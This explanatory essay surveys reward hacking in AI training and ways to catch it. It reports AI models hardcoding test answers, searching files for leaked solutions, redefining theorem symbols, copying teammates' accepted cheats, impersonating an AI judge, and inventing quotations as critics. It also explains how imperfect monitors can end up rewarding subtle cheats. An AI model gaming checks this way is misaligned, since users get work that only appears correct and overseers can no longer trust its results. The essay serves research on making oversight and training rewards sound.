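Some training methods compare several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model writes eight versions of a program and two pass the tests. If passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the two passing versions more likely, in proportion to the 0.75 by which they exceed the average, and the other six less likely, in proportion to the 0.25 by which they fall short of it. If one of the two passed only through a trick, training reinforces it exactly as much as the legitimate one.

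Unit tests check conditions that a correct solution has to meet. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that such checks can reliably reject some bad solutions but cannot reliably certify good ones. Like an accepted receipt on Pearl's network, a passed test shows that the code met a condition, but the user may have needed something else.

### A program that orders flour

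Suppose a bakery's program calculates how many 25-kilogram sacks of flour to order and rounds to the nearest whole sack. For 110 kilograms, or 4.4 sacks, it orders 4, and the bakery runs out. The owner reports the bug, and a programmer writes a test that enters 110 and expects 5. A genuine fix makes the program always round up.

A model could instead find a corrected copy of the program in the project's files and paste it in. The bakery gets correct code, but work soundness fails because the model skipped the reasoning the reward was supposed to teach. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models hard problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover it by searching the project's history, its stored versions and the rest of the file system. Gui thinks models learn this habit in training environments that do leak answers.

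Job binding fails if the model adds a line that returns 5 whenever the input is 110. The test passes, but the code still returns 10 sacks instead of 11 for a 260-kilogram order, which fills 10.4. Formal proof checkers can also accept work that doesn't solve the problem. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an AI agent that redefined the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The checker accepted the proof because the text of the theorem had not changed.

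Even the honest fix, rounding up, will not be enough if the bakery ran out mainly because the program ignores the flour used by the bakery's second shop. No test of the rounding can reveal this, because neither the bug report nor the test mentions the second shop's flour. In a currency, the corresponding question is whether someone independent of the worker ordered the job. In training, the laboratory orders every job, but it may not have specified the job people need done.

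A model can do well on one of these points and badly on another. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. But Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) describes Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly and poor at working out what the user wanted. This is an impression, not a measurement, but it is compatible with the low cheating rate, since a model can follow every rule of a task and still miss its purpose.

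### Wrong fixes that passed the tests

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked how many wrong solutions had got into the training data for a coding model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. The data consisted of 5,016 records of AI agents fixing bugs, which the developers had kept because each fix passed the tests.

Rajan took 873 fixes that each differed from the known correct fix and ran both versions on the same inputs. For 169 of them (19.4%), the results differed on a case that the bug report described. An AI reviewer judged 60 of these 169 fixes wrong (6.9% of the 873) and most of the others harmless, for instance because only the order of the results had changed. Counting every fix that either of two AI reviewers considered wrong would raise the rate to 10.5%. No person checked these judgments.

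Some of the wrong fixes were as crude as the line that returns 5 for an input of 110. One skipped the exact item the test checked. Another detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a prepared table. Others were incomplete, such as one that loaded only 400 of a program's 589 components.

The number of wrong fixes that pass the tests also depends on which model writes them. Rajan asked two Claude models to write fixes that would pass the tests for 49 tasks without solving the problem. Sonnet 4 found a passing fix that behaved differently from the correct one on 22.4% of the tasks. The newer Sonnet 5.5 did so on an average of 57.8%, with the same tests. Not every difference matters to users, but a test suite may be good enough to train one model and not its successor.

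Better tests would help, but they are hard to write. When Rajan had an AI model write tests to block the wrong fixes, 61.9% of the tests also rejected the correct fix, so they would have penalised honest work. Running each new test on both the wrong fix and the correct one exposes such mistakes, and Rajan used this check to obtain working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the same training data. The check requires a known correct fix, so it works only for problems that somebody has already solved.

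Rajan's audit shows what the tests would reward but not what a model learns from those rewards. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured cheating before and after training with rewards from a checker, including on programming problems outside the training task. On one set of harder problems, three small models cheated in 10% to 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. They cheated more often on an easier set, perhaps because working tricks are harder to find for difficult problems.

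### One accepted cheat

A checker's mistakes can also spread without any further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which AI agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions prohibited writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task within the rules.

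Agents working alone broke the rule 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of one another's submissions, and told them the system would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Most of the increase seems to have come from the sentence about acceptance. Of 68 agents who worked alone but read the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who were in teams but did not read it.

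When the record showed a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The agents may have taken the acceptance as permission, or they may have learned a method that worked. Vaid found evidence for both. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so the acceptance mattered. But when an AI reviewer checked the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

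A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before a cheat was labelled as accepted than afterwards. With a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the earlier cheat, compared with 82% when the record labelled it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

These figures don't apply to every model. Vaid used a single OpenAI model in most of the experiments, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the figures are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

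### Proposals that no test can score

Much of the work that laboratories would like to automate has no tests. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) examined whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, where a poor choice of direction can waste months. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and uses only judgements the researchers were strongly confident about.

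The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Random guessing would match the researchers on 55 or more pairs about one time in 26, and the benchmark included several models, so even the best score is weak evidence of any judgement. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, but on only about 4 of the other 18. Models may give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers the question.

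The human standard is uncertain too. Before discussion and filtering for confidence, estimated agreement between researchers was only 53%. The labels also record researchers' opinions of a proposal, since nobody carried out the research to see whether it worked. Bittensor is similar in that the validators' consensus is the only standard for much of the work.

Random mistakes by a judge would mostly slow training down, because good proposals would still score higher on average. A consistent mistake is worse. If a judge overrates proposals that repeat the question's wording, training will produce a model that repeats it.

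### A judge that the model learned to impersonate

Google DeepMind researchers observed this with mathematics problems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge voted on each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure what the model learned.

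The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, although its reward kept rising. It had started to insert comments in the judge's voice, use authoritative language and declare problems flawed. By 30% of the way through training, it impersonated the judge or another participant in about 90% of its solutions. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

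A laboratory with the correct answers could have stopped training at the peak, but it would not have needed the judge. A laboratory without them could use a stronger judge, if it has one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two AI judges that scored answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria. The weak judge agreed with a panel of reference models 76% to 82% of the time, and the strong one 92%. Training against the strong judge led to less gaming, but throughout training the panel still rejected some of the points that the judge newly credited.

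### Debate before a weaker judge

In a debate, two AI models argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise models that are better than their judges. Suppose one model presents a solution of 40 lines, and the other model objects that line 23 divides by a number that might be zero. A judge who couldn't have found the solution may still be able to check line 23. Truebit narrows disputes in a similar way, but its miners settle the last step by running it, while the judge in a debate may still get that step wrong.

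Kenton and colleagues trained the same model to act as both solver and critic. The solver wrote a solution, the critic read it and wrote an objection, and a judge read both. If six of the judge's eight votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The critic gained by finding any weakness that the judge would believe.

With debate, the judge's decisions stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy did not collapse. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the small gain in accuracy, because without correct answers nobody would know when to stop training.

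The critic also learned to game the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections, which swayed the judge, and it soon won almost every debate. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which also prevents it from explaining subtle errors. In one version, they instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because only attacks increased its reward. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy to nearly the level reached with the stronger judge.

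Narrowing the dispute also helped less in this experiment because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was. A flawed solution can still reach the correct answer, so after finding an error the judge might have to solve the problem itself.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge verifies the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Debate helped in the three of five model combinations that met both conditions. In the other two, the judge verified much less once a critic had spoken. A critic can therefore make a judge less likely to check for itself, which worsens a form of the verifier's dilemma.

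In another method, the two models resolve their disagreement step by step before the judge decides. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this method improved on debate by 6.3% for the weakest judge but did slightly worse for two stronger ones. Its weakness is that the models may agree on a mistake they share.

People may benefit more from debate than AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single expert who might be arguing for either side did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. The human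 result is encouraging but modest, since random guessing would give 50% and about half of the human judges began with a mistaken belief about the technology.

### Solutions written for a weaker checker

A laboratory can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. In a prover-verifier game, one model, the prover, writes solutions and a smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether they are correct. Sometimes the prover's task is to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer, and the verifier trains on these too. Ideally, the verifier accepts every correct solution from the honest prover and rejects every wrong one, however persuasive.

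A model trained to be easy to check may become worse at solving problems. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites an experiment by Kirchner and colleagues in which such a model solved 60% of a set of school mathematics problems, while a model trained only to give correct answers solved 80%. Kirchner and colleagues called this difference the legibility tax.

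Kim and Lee avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. They first train a solver only to be correct, then train a translator to rewrite its work in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. For each correct answer, the translator gets a higher reward when the verifier rates its version as more convincing. A second version of the translator tries to make wrong answers convincing, which helps the verifier learn to spot errors.

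In one test, the solver's accuracy was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after. A single model doing both jobs reached only 22.3%. In the second round of training, the deceptive translator took longer to find arguments that convinced the verifier, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool.

Kim and Lee did not test whether the solutions became easier for people to check. They observed only that the translations generally became shorter and better organised. They used small, old models and simple problems, and an even smaller verifier brought limited improvement. They proved that the ideal outcome of the game has the desired properties, but actual training only approximates that outcome. Similarly, proof-of-learning's checks caught less than its designers expected.

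The method also needs problems with known answers, so that the verifier can learn which solutions are wrong. It could help with harder problems only if the model still writes clearly, and the verifier still spots mistakes, when nobody knows the answers.

### What a laboratory controls

A laboratory has several advantages over an open network. It chooses the tasks, so a model cannot set itself easy work, and it knows which model made each attempt, so false identities gain nothing. It can also keep some tests secret and compare solutions with human ones. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into the reward. A second model learns to distinguish human solutions from the trained model's, and part of the trained model's reward depends on how hard its solutions are to distinguish. In a simple test, this nearly eliminated cheating while keeping scores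 high. The method requires human examples, and it rewards resemblance to them, which is only a proxy for quality.

The laboratory's problem is also worse than a currency's because training can find a gap in the reward without anybody looking for one. In Pearl's case, somebody had to realise that multiplying random matrices would earn coins. If one training attempt in 10,000 happens to contain a shortcut that passes the tests, a run of a million attempts will contain about a hundred, and rewarding each one makes the next more likely.

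A model might also learn to pursue whatever it believes the grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined this by changing a model's beliefs about its grader and measuring the change in its behaviour. Apollo Research, which did the study with OpenAI, reports an average shift towards the grader's preferences of 33% in an open OpenAI model and 86% in a version trained to cheat. A model like this could exploit a new grader's weaknesses as soon as it had information about them.

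Penalties also work differently in training. In a compute marketplace, a large enough deposit deters cheating even if checks are rare. But a monitor in training usually catches some kinds of cheating more often than others. Suppose it catches 90% of crude cheats and 10% of subtle ones, and an attempt scores 1 if it gets through and −1 if the monitor flags it. Crude cheats then average −0.8 and subtle ones +0.8, so training removes the crude cheats and reinforces the subtle ones.

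*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the monitor without penalizing the model. Whenever the monitor flags an attempt, training stores what the model learns from that attempt in a separate set of weights, which the laboratory deletes after training. In their experiments, this could also remove kinds of cheating the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. A proof-of-useful-work network could not do anything similar to its miners. Hu and colleagues have so far tried the method only on small models with simple monitors.
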